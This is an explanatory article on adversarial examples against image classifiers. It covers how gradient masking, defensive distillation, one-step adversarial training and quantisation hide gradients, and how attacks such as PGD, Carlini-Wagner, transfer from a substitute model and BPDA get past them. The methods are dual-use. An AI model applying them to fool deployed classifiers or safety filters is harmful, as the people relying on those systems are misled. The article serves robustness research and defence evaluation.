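# Gradient masking, input modification and null classes as defences against adversarial examples

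## What are adversarial examples, and what does each defence change?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy shifted every pixel value in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. An image classifier then labelled the picture a gibbon with high confidence. The effect can survive printing. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) shows a picture of a washing machine, printed on ordinary paper and photographed with a phone, that a classifier labels as a safe.

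Some defences hide the gradients that attackers follow, some alter the input before it reaches the model, and some add an output class meaning "not a valid input". To judge any of them, we need to know what an attacker computes.

### The classifier and its gradient

A classifier takes an input $x$, here an image written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. A neural network first computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, $Z(x)$. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities that sum to 1:

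$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the model answers with the first class.

The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly a model with weights $\theta$ does on an input $x$ whose correct label is $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $-\log F(x)_y$. In the small example, it is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. Training differentiates the loss with respect to the weights and changes them to reduce it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and differentiates the same loss with respect to the pixels to get the input gradient, $\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$. For each pixel value, the gradient contains the rate at which the loss rises or falls as that value increases.

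### How small is small?

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adversarial example by two conditions: the distance between $x$ and the altered input $x'$ is small, and the model's label for $x'$ differs from the true label of $x$. To make "small" testable, researchers fix a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ and require $\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon$ in a stated norm. The two common norms are

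$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

An ℓ∞ bound limits the largest change to any single pixel value, but not how many values change. An ℓ2 bound limits the Euclidean distance between the original and modified images, so it allows many tiny changes or a few larger ones.

Most of the figures below come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The standard ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, which lets each colour value move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The standard ℓ2 budget is 0.5. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and moving all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. That is more than three times the ℓ2 budget, so a robustness figure means little unless its norm and budget are given.

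Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that neither norm accurately measures what people see. They also distinguish untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong label, from targeted attacks, which are harder because they must produce one particular wrong label.

### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the weakness using only a linear score, $w^\top x$. Adding a perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w^\top \delta$. If each pixel can change by at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation that raises the score most is $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which changes every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. With $n$ pixels and weights of average magnitude $m$, the score then rises by $\varepsilon m n$.

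An image of a handwritten digit in the MNIST data set has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If every weight has size 0.02, shifting a pixel by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the score lowers it by only 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. Shifting all 784 pixels this way lowers it by 0.002 × 784 = 1.568. If a positive score means "seven" and a negative one "three", an image that scored +1 now scores −0.57 and is classified as a three.

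Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on the score. If each pixel changes by 0.1, up or down at random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift in the score is 0.002 × √784 = 0.056, which is 1/28 of the shift from the aligned perturbation. The effect of a perturbation therefore depends much more on its direction than on its size, and the input gradient gives that direction.

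The number of pixels matters too, because the sum grows with it while the ℓ∞ budget stays fixed. This fits a result from Carlini and Wagner, who made Inception v3, a network for 299 × 299-pixel photographs, misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

### Three attacks

A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image it often behaves as if it were. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues applies the linear recipe directly, with the input gradient in place of the weights:

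$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method computes only one gradient per example. On MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, it raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%.

One long step can overshoot, since the gradient describes the loss only near the starting point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

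$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, four steps can reach the edge from the original image, so a ten-step attack has some room to change direction.

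In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how well PGD finds the worst-case perturbation by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but with very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The evidence comes from experiments on networks with informative gradients, so it doesn't support the conjecture for defences that make gradients uninformative.

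The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem round. Instead of fixing the budget and raising the loss, it fixes a wrong label $t$ and looks for the nearest image that gets it. In its ℓ2 form it searches for the $w$ that minimises

$$\big\|x' - x\big\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x'), \qquad x' = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w) + 1\big),$$

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The first term keeps the image close to the original. The second falls as the target's logit rises relative to the largest other logit, and stops falling once the target leads by $\kappa$, so a larger $\kappa$ yields a more confident mistake. The $\tanh$ keeps every pixel between 0 and 1 without clipping, and a search over $c$ finds the smallest value for which the attack still succeeds. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of $f$ and found that the choice changed the size of the perturbation by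 up to a factor of three. The version above, which uses logits, is based on the best of them.

All this takes a lot of computation. Their comparison used 20 values of $c$ with 10,000 gradient steps each, or 200,000 steps per image, while the fast gradient sign method takes one.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture, its weights and the defence. If the defence uses random numbers, Athalye and colleagues assume the attacker knows the distribution of those numbers but not the values drawn. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and read outputs, so they cannot compute the input gradient.

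Black-box attackers can still succeed because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an example made for one model also fools another. The attacker trains a substitute model to imitate the target, uses the substitute's gradients to make adversarial examples, and sends them to the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports testing this attack on commercial classification services from Amazon and Google. With only 800 queries to each service, the attack made Amazon's system misclassify 96.19% of the adversarial examples and Google's 88.94%. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) shows that the attack can also get past gradient masking, the general name for any effect that leaves a model without gradients useful to an attacker, because it doesn't use the target's gradients.

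An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. An attack with white-box access is not necessarily adaptive, because a researcher can have all of a model's weights and still run a standard PGD attack without checking whether the defence has made it useless. OpenAI said the defences it had tested by 2017 failed because each blocked one kind of attack but left another open to an attacker who knew the defence.

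Defences are usually scored by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. This is an upper bound on accuracy against the best possible attack within that budget, because the attack used may miss adversarial examples that a better one would find.

### Adversarial training, the baseline

The plainest defence is to train on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues did so with their one-step attack, and the error of their MNIST network on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left it at 86.2% or worse. Mądry and colleagues replaced the single step with PGD and stated the aim as a min-max problem:

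$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the allowed perturbation with the highest loss for each training image. The outer minimum is ordinary training on these perturbed images. In practice, each training step draws a batch of images, runs PGD on each against the current weights, and updates the weights on the perturbed batch. The next step computes fresh perturbations, since the old ones were computed for the old weights. If the exact inner maximum were small for an image, no allowed perturbation could make the model misclassify it. PGD gives only a lower bound on that maximum, so a small value is evidence of robustness, not proof.

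In 2017 this gave 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The next year Athalye and colleagues attacked the method and measured 47%, which was consistent with the original claim.

Progress since then has been slow and has taken a lot of computation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes a large network trained on 500 million samples, mostly synthetic images. The network correctly classifies 93.68% of unaltered test images and 73.71% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes refined versions of PGD and a black-box search. AutoAttack is the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard where researchers can also submit adaptive attacks on the entries.

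The highest figure on that leaderboard is slightly better. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, a survey of its 186 adversarially trained models from July 2026, gives these leaders:

| Data set and budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
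| ImageNet (1,000 classes), ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model reaches 99.5% on unaltered images, so the top robust one gives up about six points there.

The 75.28% comes from adversarial training combined with a step added afterwards. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) modified Bartoldson and colleagues' trained network so that it replaces any internal value close to its average with the average itself. Small changes in that range then have no effect, and the gradient through them is zero. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that this masks gradients. To check whether the gain was real, they ran a separate black-box attack and an adaptive one. Most of the gain survived, but these tests used a much smaller network than the record one. The safer figure for adversarial training by itself is 73.71%. *VanillaBench* and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged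 Sword* (2026) differ on which network leads, since the latter still ranks the one without the added step first.

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on this benchmark will level off near 90%, not 100%, however much computing power goes into training. This is partly because some perturbations within the budget change what the picture shows. Three members of the team and GPT-4 relabelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong, and the team used the new labels to judge that 727 no longer fairly depicted their original class. Without those images, the network's score rises to 79.49%. The 90% is a rough estimate, since only three people, all from the team, judged the images, but it suggests that the remaining gap is smaller than a comparison with 100% implies.

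Any other defence has to offer some benefit over this baseline under an attack that takes the defence into account. Gradient masking changes the gradient that an attacker can compute, input modification changes the input that reaches the classifier, and a null class changes the set of answers that the classifier can give. These kinds of defence overlap. For instance, many preprocessors that alter an input use steps with no usable derivative, so they also mask gradients.

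## How does a model come to hide its gradients?

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, by Nicolas Papernot and five colleagues, introduced the term "gradient masking" for defences that produce a model without useful gradients. Its example was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar training example. A tiny change to the input almost never changes which training example is most similar, so the output has no slope for an attacker to follow. The classifier is still easy to fool, because adversarial examples for a smoothed version of it often work on the original too.

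OpenAI made the same point with a thought experiment. Suppose a model's output for a picture is "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". A tiny change to the picture shifts these numbers slightly, and the gradient shows which changes raise the probability of "cat". Now suppose the same model outputs only its top label, "airplane". A tiny change no longer affects the output, so the gradient is zero. But every picture that the model used to label a cat still gets that label, including the adversarial ones.

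The linear digit classifier from the previous section is another example. A small shift in every pixel made it classify a seven as a three. If it output only the digit, the derivative at the original image would be zero, but it would still classify the shifted image as a three. Removing the gradient makes adversarial examples harder to find without eliminating any of them.

### Where the gradient gets lost

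For a model that uses softmax and cross-entropy, the input gradient splits into two factors. Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, use this split to work out why attacks fail. In the notation used so far, it is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_i \big(F(x)_i - y_i\big)\,\nabla_x Z(x)_i ,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The bracket is the error signal, which measures how far each probability is from its label. The other factor measures how each logit responds to the pixels.

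If the model gives the correct class a probability of almost exactly 1, its output is saturated. Every error signal is then close to zero, and so is the gradient, even if the logits respond strongly to the pixels.

A non-differentiable step such as rounding makes the other factor zero or undefined. If a defence rounds pixel values to one decimal place, 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5, and the derivative there is zero. At 0.55, where the output jumps from 0.5 to 0.6, the derivative is undefined.

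Long loops of computation can have a similar effect. Some defences run the input through a network many times before classifying it, for instance to rebuild it with a generative model. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the passes. Over 100 passes, the gradient shrinks by a factor of about 10³⁰ if each pass halves it, or grows by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁷ if each pass increases it by 50%.

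If a model is randomised, the attacker computes a gradient that is correct for one draw of the random numbers, but the model will use a different draw when it classifies the adversarial example. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the loss in 60% of draws and lowers it in the rest. An attacker who computes the gradient from a single draw will change that pixel in the wrong direction 40% of the time.

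Finally, the loss surface may curve sharply near the input. The gradient is then exact, but it describes such a small neighbourhood that following it for the whole perturbation budget moves the input in the wrong direction.

Athalye and colleagues sort obfuscated gradients into three types: shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding. The causes above map onto them as follows.

| Cause | Gradient that the attacker computes | Type |
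|---|---|---|
| Non-differentiable or quantised step | Zero, undefined or wrong | Shattered |
| Randomness at test time | Correct for one draw only | Stochastic |
| Long loop | Far too small or far too large | Vanishing or exploding |
| Saturated output | So small that it may round to zero | Vanishing |
| Loss surface bent near the input | Exact, but misleading over the full budget | Closest to shattered |

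*Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) gives examples of each type from the defences of 2017 and 2018. Some shattered the gradients by dividing the input into discrete levels. One made them stochastic by switching off a random subset of the network's internal values, and others made them vanish or explode by processing the input with generative networks.

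The last row of the table is harder to classify than the others. Athalye and colleagues count a gradient as shattered if following it fails to raise the loss globally, even when every operation is differentiable, and a bent loss surface fits this definition. But they reserve the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose construction necessarily masks gradients. They contrast these with models that come to mask gradients through training, and give a network with a bent loss surface as an example.

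A designer may hide the gradients by accident, for example by adding a rounding step to remove noise without noticing that it also shatters the gradients. Accidental masking is more likely to mislead than deliberate masking, because a team that doesn't know its gradients are useless has no reason to doubt the result when a standard attack fails. OpenAI concluded in 2017 that both leading defences of the time, defensive distillation and adversarial training, masked gradients by accident. Mądry and colleagues then published a multi-step version of adversarial training, which Athalye and colleagues later tested and judged free of the problem.

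### Defensive distillation

Distillation began as a way to shrink models: a small network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned it into a defence by keeping both networks the same size. The method depends on a softmax with a temperature $T$:

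$$F_T(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j/T}}$$

A high temperature evens out the probabilities. At $T = 100$, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330, whereas the ordinary softmax ($T = 1$) gives the first class 0.67.

The defender trains a first network at a high temperature on the ordinary labels, then runs it on the training images and records its probabilities. A badly written seven might get 0.6 for "seven" and 0.4 for "one". The defender then trains a second network, with the same architecture and temperature, to reproduce these soft labels, and sets its temperature back to 1 before using it.

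Papernot and colleagues expected this to make the network less sensitive to its input. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial F_T(x)_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{1}{T}\,F_T(x)_i \sum_l F_T(x)_l \left(\frac{\partial Z(x)_i}{\partial x_j} - \frac{\partial Z(x)_l}{\partial x_j}\right),$$

so for fixed logits, a higher temperature means a smaller response to each pixel. They supposed that training would store this low sensitivity in the weights, where it would survive the return to $T = 1$, though they said that this step needed more formal analysis.

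Defensive distillation appeared to work very well in tests. The test attack changed up to 112 of an image's most influential input values by a large amount, and it targeted each of the nine wrong classes for 100 images. At $T = 100$, distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than 1.4 percentage points. The distilled network's gradients also nearly vanished. Its average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

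The weak point was the assumption of fixed logits, because training changes them. To produce confident probabilities after division by $T$, the network learns logits about $T$ times larger. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute values of an image's logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at $T = 100$. When the temperature returns to 1, these larger logits go into the softmax undivided, and the output saturates.

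If the correct logit in a two-class model leads the other by 2, the error signal has size $1/(1 + e^2) \approx 0.12$, which is large enough for an attack. If distillation raises the lead to 200, the error signal shrinks to about $e^{-200}$, or 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. Even the fast gradient sign method then can't tell which way to change the input, because zero has no sign.

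The logits still have a usable gradient. They now respond to each pixel about 100 times more strongly than before, so an attacker can differentiate the lead directly. The attacker can also divide the logits by 100 before the softmax, which brings the lead back to 2 and the error signal back to 0.12. This doesn't change the model's answers, because dividing by a positive number never changes which logit is largest.

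Carlini and Wagner's first attack used this division and a changed rule for choosing pixels. It produced the intended wrong label for 96.4% of MNIST images by changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and needed slightly more pixels. These results show little sign that distillation protected the network, though they don't show that it made the network more vulnerable, because Carlini and Wagner had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

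Carlini and Wagner followed up a month later with logit-based attacks that succeeded every time on distilled networks for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The original work had found that higher temperatures gave more protection, and they reproduced that result with the older attack. With their own ℓ2 attack on MNIST, temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the size of the perturbation needed. They judged that distillation added almost no value, although on CIFAR-10 it raised the average ℓ2 perturbation for a randomly chosen target from 0.33 to 0.60.

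Saturation doesn't explain every failed attack on distilled networks. The older attack also failed in a version that used logits directly, because it gave equal weight to changes in all of them. Raising a very unlikely class's logit from −100 to −90 doesn't affect the answer, but the attack would not change a pixel that did this, even if the pixel also helped the target class. Distillation made such irrelevant changes about 100 times larger. Dividing the logits by $T$ also doesn't make the fast gradient sign method work, and Carlini and Wagner said they couldn't explain why. Effective perturbations do exist, since *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* reports that fast-gradient examples computed on an undistilled substitute model fooled distilled networks at all three temperatures tested.

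Aiming at a particular wrong class can also restore the gradient. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) shows that a simple targeted version of the fast gradient sign method gets past distillation. The formula for the error signal suggests why. When the attacker replaces the true label with the target's, the target class has a probability near 0 and a label of 1, while the current top class has a probability near 1 and a label of 0, so both error signals are close to their maximum size. This only helps if the software computes the logarithm and the softmax together, because a probability computed first may round to zero.

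The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) classes distillation as a form of gradient masking. It also reports that Papernot and colleagues later extended their distillation method to deal with its numerical instabilities.

### Single-step adversarial training

Distillation hides gradients by making them tiny. Adversarial training with a one-step attack can leave them large and make them misleading.

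PGD training takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary training, and one-step attacks need far less. An early attempt at adversarial training at ImageNet scale therefore used a single gradient step per image. The resulting network, an Inception v3, resisted one-step attacks but not multi-step ones. Its makers still expected it to be safe from black-box attackers, because multi-step examples did not transfer reliably between models. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that it was vulnerable to black-box attacks.

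They traced the failure to the training objective. One-step training replaces the worst case in the min-max problem with $x_{\text{FGSM}}$, the output of the fast gradient sign method or a close variant. The loss on these examples can be low for two reasons:

$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \approx \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx 0$$

$$\text{or} \qquad L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

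The top line describes a robust model, and the bottom line describes one on which the one-step attack simply works badly. The weights determine the attack's gradient as well as the loss, so training can reduce the loss by making the attack weaker. Tramèr and colleagues call this outcome a degenerate minimum.

A very small bend in the loss is enough. Suppose the loss depends on the shift $\delta$ of one pixel as

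$$L(\delta) = 3 + 10\,\delta - 0.02\sin(1000\,\delta).$$

The loss rises steadily with $\delta$, apart from a ripple that never exceeds 0.02. At $\delta = 0$, however, the ripple changes the slope from 10 to $10 - 20 = -10$. An attacker who follows the gradient and can change the pixel by at most 0.1 will darken it, lowering the loss from 3 to 1.99. Brightening it by 0.1 would have raised the loss to 4.01.

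Tramèr and colleagues found signs of such bending in the ImageNet network. On average, the one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack reached on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The directions of the two attacks also agreed less on the adversarially trained network, with a cosine similarity of 0.02 instead of 0.13. Yet this network had larger gradients, with an average norm of 0.17 against 0.10, so checking only for vanishing gradients would not have revealed the problem.

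The trained network was more vulnerable to adversarial examples computed on another model than to those computed on itself. With a budget of 16/256, one-step examples computed on the trained network gave it an error rate of 26.6%, while examples computed on an undefended Inception v4 gave it 36.3%. An ordinary Inception v3 showed the usual pattern, with an error rate of 69.6% on examples from its own gradients and 43.8% on those from Inception v4. Examples computed on the trained network were also less effective against Inception v4, causing an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for examples computed on the ordinary network. The trained network's gradients therefore produced weaker adversarial examples against both itself and Inception v4, which means it had not just learned to recognise one kind of attack.

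Tramèr and colleagues also built a one-step attack that moves the image a short distance in a random direction before taking the gradient. In the ripple example, the slope is $10 - 20\cos(1000\,\delta)$, which is positive over two thirds of each cycle, so the gradient after a small random move would usually give the attacker the right direction.

Whether one-step adversarial training masks gradients seems to depend on the perturbation size used in training. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* reports a test on MNIST with attacks of size 0.3. A network trained with perturbations of size 0.15 misclassified 10.12% of the examples computed from its own gradients, but 38.54% of those computed from a substitute model's. Training with size 0.3 reduced these figures to 0.91% and 1.31%. That looks like real robustness to this attack, but MNIST is an easy test. Tramèr and colleagues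 point out that turning every pixel black or white gives similar robustness there without adversarial training.

One remedy is ensemble adversarial training, which adds training examples computed on other, fixed networks. The network being trained has no influence on those examples, so it can't lower its loss by weakening them. One network trained this way won the first round of a 2017 competition on defences, in which the attacks were black-box. The method was designed for that setting, and its success there is little evidence that it resists white-box attacks.

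The problem returned when researchers went back to one-step training to save computation. They call it catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a run in which robust accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch (one pass through the training data). The network still resisted the one-step attack used in training, so nothing in the training logs looked wrong.

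The cause is still under study. The same paper, from November 2026, attributes the collapse to a gradual drift of the weights in a direction that the training objective doesn't reflect. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a planted pattern that triggers a fixed response from a model. On this account, the network overfits to the one-step perturbation as if it were that pattern. Both explanations could be right, since one concerns how the weights move and the other what the network learns.

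Most remedies try to make the training attack less predictable or more effective. *SORA* (2026) credits Wong and colleagues with showing in 2020 that starting the one-step attack from a random point can prevent the collapse. Tramèr and colleagues used much the same random step to attack such networks. A later method, N-FGSM, draws the starting noise from a range wider than the budget and doesn't clip the result. Other methods penalise the abnormal adversarial examples that seem to trigger the collapse, or adapt the step size to each image.

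*FastAT Benchmark* (2026) adds methods that start from earlier perturbations or from one perturbation that works on many images, as well as FreeAT, which replays each batch several times and reuses the gradients. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) reports that N-FGSM prevents catastrophic overfitting, but that many of the fast methods can still suffer from it. A model trained with a one-step method therefore needs to be tested with a multi-step attack throughout training, because the attack it trains on cannot reveal the overfitting.

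### Quantised networks

Some models lose their gradients for reasons unrelated to security. Engineers often quantise a network to fit it onto a small device, storing its weights and internal values as low-precision numbers, commonly 8-bit integers. The rounding function's derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

Gupta and Ajanthan studied the extreme case, binary networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. Under PGD at 8/255, a full-precision network had 0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A binary one had 26.98%, which fell to 17.91% when the attack used 20 random starts. A different architecture that also had binary internal values kept 59.26% after 20 starts. But running the attack for more steps didn't make it more effective, and adversarial examples made on a full-precision network did more damage than those made with the binary network's own gradients.

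These networks contained no randomness, and ordinary gradient-based methods could train them, so Gupta and Ajanthan blamed vanishing gradients. Their fix, similar to the one for distillation, was to multiply the logits by a positive number $\beta$, which leaves the model's predicted classes unchanged. A smaller $\beta$ restores a saturated error signal but also reduces the logits' response to the pixels, so the attacker has to balance the two effects. With a well-chosen $\beta$, gradient attacks succeeded almost every time.

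Results for eight-bit models on microcontrollers are similar. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) attacked such a model for CIFAR-10 by training a full-precision surrogate on its outputs and running PGD on the surrogate. They compared their results with those of Costa and Pinto (2024), who applied existing attacks to the same kind of model. Accuracy before the attacks was about 85% to 88%, and the table shows what remained after each one.

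| Attack | 8-bit model | 32-bit model |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO (estimates gradients from confidence scores) | 87.5% | 24.7% |
| Square Attack, ℓ∞ (random search using confidence scores) | 82.3% | 6.1% |
| PGD on a surrogate | 38.0% | 40.2% |
| Boundary Attack (uses labels only) | 6.5% | 7.7% |

Quantisation gives no advantage against the surrogate attack, which uses the same budget of 8/255 on both models, although it looks like a powerful defence against ZOO and the Square Attack. Huckelberry and colleagues attribute this apparent robustness to gradient masking. That explains ZOO's failure, but the Square Attack never uses a gradient. It may fail because, as Costa and Pinto suggest, rounding can erase small perturbations before they affect the output. The Boundary Attack also needed larger changes to the input to fool the 8-bit model, up to 0.08 per pixel value instead of 0.01, so the table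 doesn't rule out some real difference between the models.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing LLMs in the Wild* that rounding also gives a false sense of security for language models that run on phones and other local devices, because an attacker can develop the attack using a smooth, full-precision copy of the model.

But quantisation doesn't always produce misleading test results. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, tested 8-bit networks that decode imagined movements from recordings of brain activity. One network kept 22.57% accuracy under a direct PGD attack and 22.78% against examples transferred from its full-precision version. The full-precision version kept 22.83% under direct attack. The close match suggests that the direct attack on the 8-bit network had found usable gradients.

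The difference probably comes from how they computed those gradients. Rehman and Shafique attacked a differentiable simulation of the 8-bit network. They then checked one set of the simulated networks against versions running on a real device, and 95% to 98% of the predictions agreed. An attacker who differentiates the deployed integer arithmetic directly would still get gradients of zero. In both studies, the 8-bit models were about as vulnerable as the full-precision ones once the attack had a smooth network to differentiate.

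## How can an attack succeed without useful gradients?

Masking a model's gradients leaves its mistakes where they were. The attacker loses one way of finding them. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, define what an attack $A$ misses as the model's obscurity to that attack:

$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta, A) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(\theta, A(x), y\big)\Big]$$

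The first term is the average loss at the worst perturbation within the budget, and the second is the average loss at the perturbation the attack finds. A robust model has a low first term, whereas masking lowers only the second. Nobody can compute the first term exactly for a large network, but every stronger attack gives a better lower bound on it. For example, if a defended model keeps 75% accuracy under one attack and 10% under another, the first attack missed adversarial examples for at least 65% of the inputs.

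The stronger attack can repair the model's gradient, take a gradient from another model, or search without one.

### Changing the loss

When the output is saturated, the gradient vanishes in the last step of the computation, between the logits and the loss. The attacker can skip that step by minimising the margin between the correct logit and its nearest rival:

$$J(x) = Z(x)_y - \max_{j \ne y} Z(x)_j$$

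The margin is negative exactly when the model gets the input wrong. Its gradient is the difference between the gradients of two logits, and it doesn't shrink as the model becomes more confident, so an attacker can still use it on a distilled network. Uesato and colleagues used the margin as the loss in their attacks because logits respond to the input more linearly than probabilities do.

Changing the loss doesn't help if the gradient disappears earlier in the computation. If there is a rounding step between the pixels and the logits, the margin's gradient with respect to the pixels is also zero.

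### Backward pass differentiable approximation

Athalye and colleagues developed backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for shattered gradients. Software computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the input through the model and produces the loss. The backward pass starts at the loss and multiplies the derivatives of the steps in reverse order. One step with a derivative of zero makes the whole product zero, so BPDA replaces that step's derivative and nothing else:

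1. Run the input forwards through the real defence and the classifier.
2. Work backwards from the loss as usual until the non-differentiable step.
3. There, use the derivative of a smooth function that behaves similarly.
4. Change the input by one PGD step and start again.

Many preprocessors $g$ return an image close to the one they receive, so $g(x) \approx x$. The simplest stand-in is then the identity function, whose derivative is 1:

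$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x = \hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x = g(\hat{x})}$$

In practice, the attacker preprocesses the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, and applies that gradient to the original image.

In a one-pixel example, a preprocessor $g$ rounds the pixel $x$ to one decimal place. The score is $10\,(g(x) - 0.45)$, and its sign determines the classifier's answer. At $x = 0.44$, the pixel rounds to 0.4 and the score is −0.5. The true derivative is 0, because the pixel still rounds to 0.4 after a tiny change. The attacker instead treats $g$ as the identity, which gives a derivative of 10, and so brightens the pixel. A step of 0.02 takes it to 0.46, which rounds to 0.5. The score becomes +0.5, which changes the classifier's answer.

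The stand-in also keeps the attack moving when a step doesn't change the score. With steps of 0.005, the first step reaches 0.445 and the score stays at −0.5. The estimated derivative is still 10, so the attacker continues, and the third step reaches 0.455 and flips the score's sign.

If a step changes the form of its input, the identity won't do. Thermometer encoding, one of the defences that Athalye and colleagues attacked, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. Entry $k$ of $l$ is 1 if the value exceeds $k/l$, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Their stand-in for entry $k$ was

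$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min\big(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1\big),$$

which rises steadily once the value passes the threshold. For 0.66, the first six entries have a derivative of 1 and the last four a derivative of 0.

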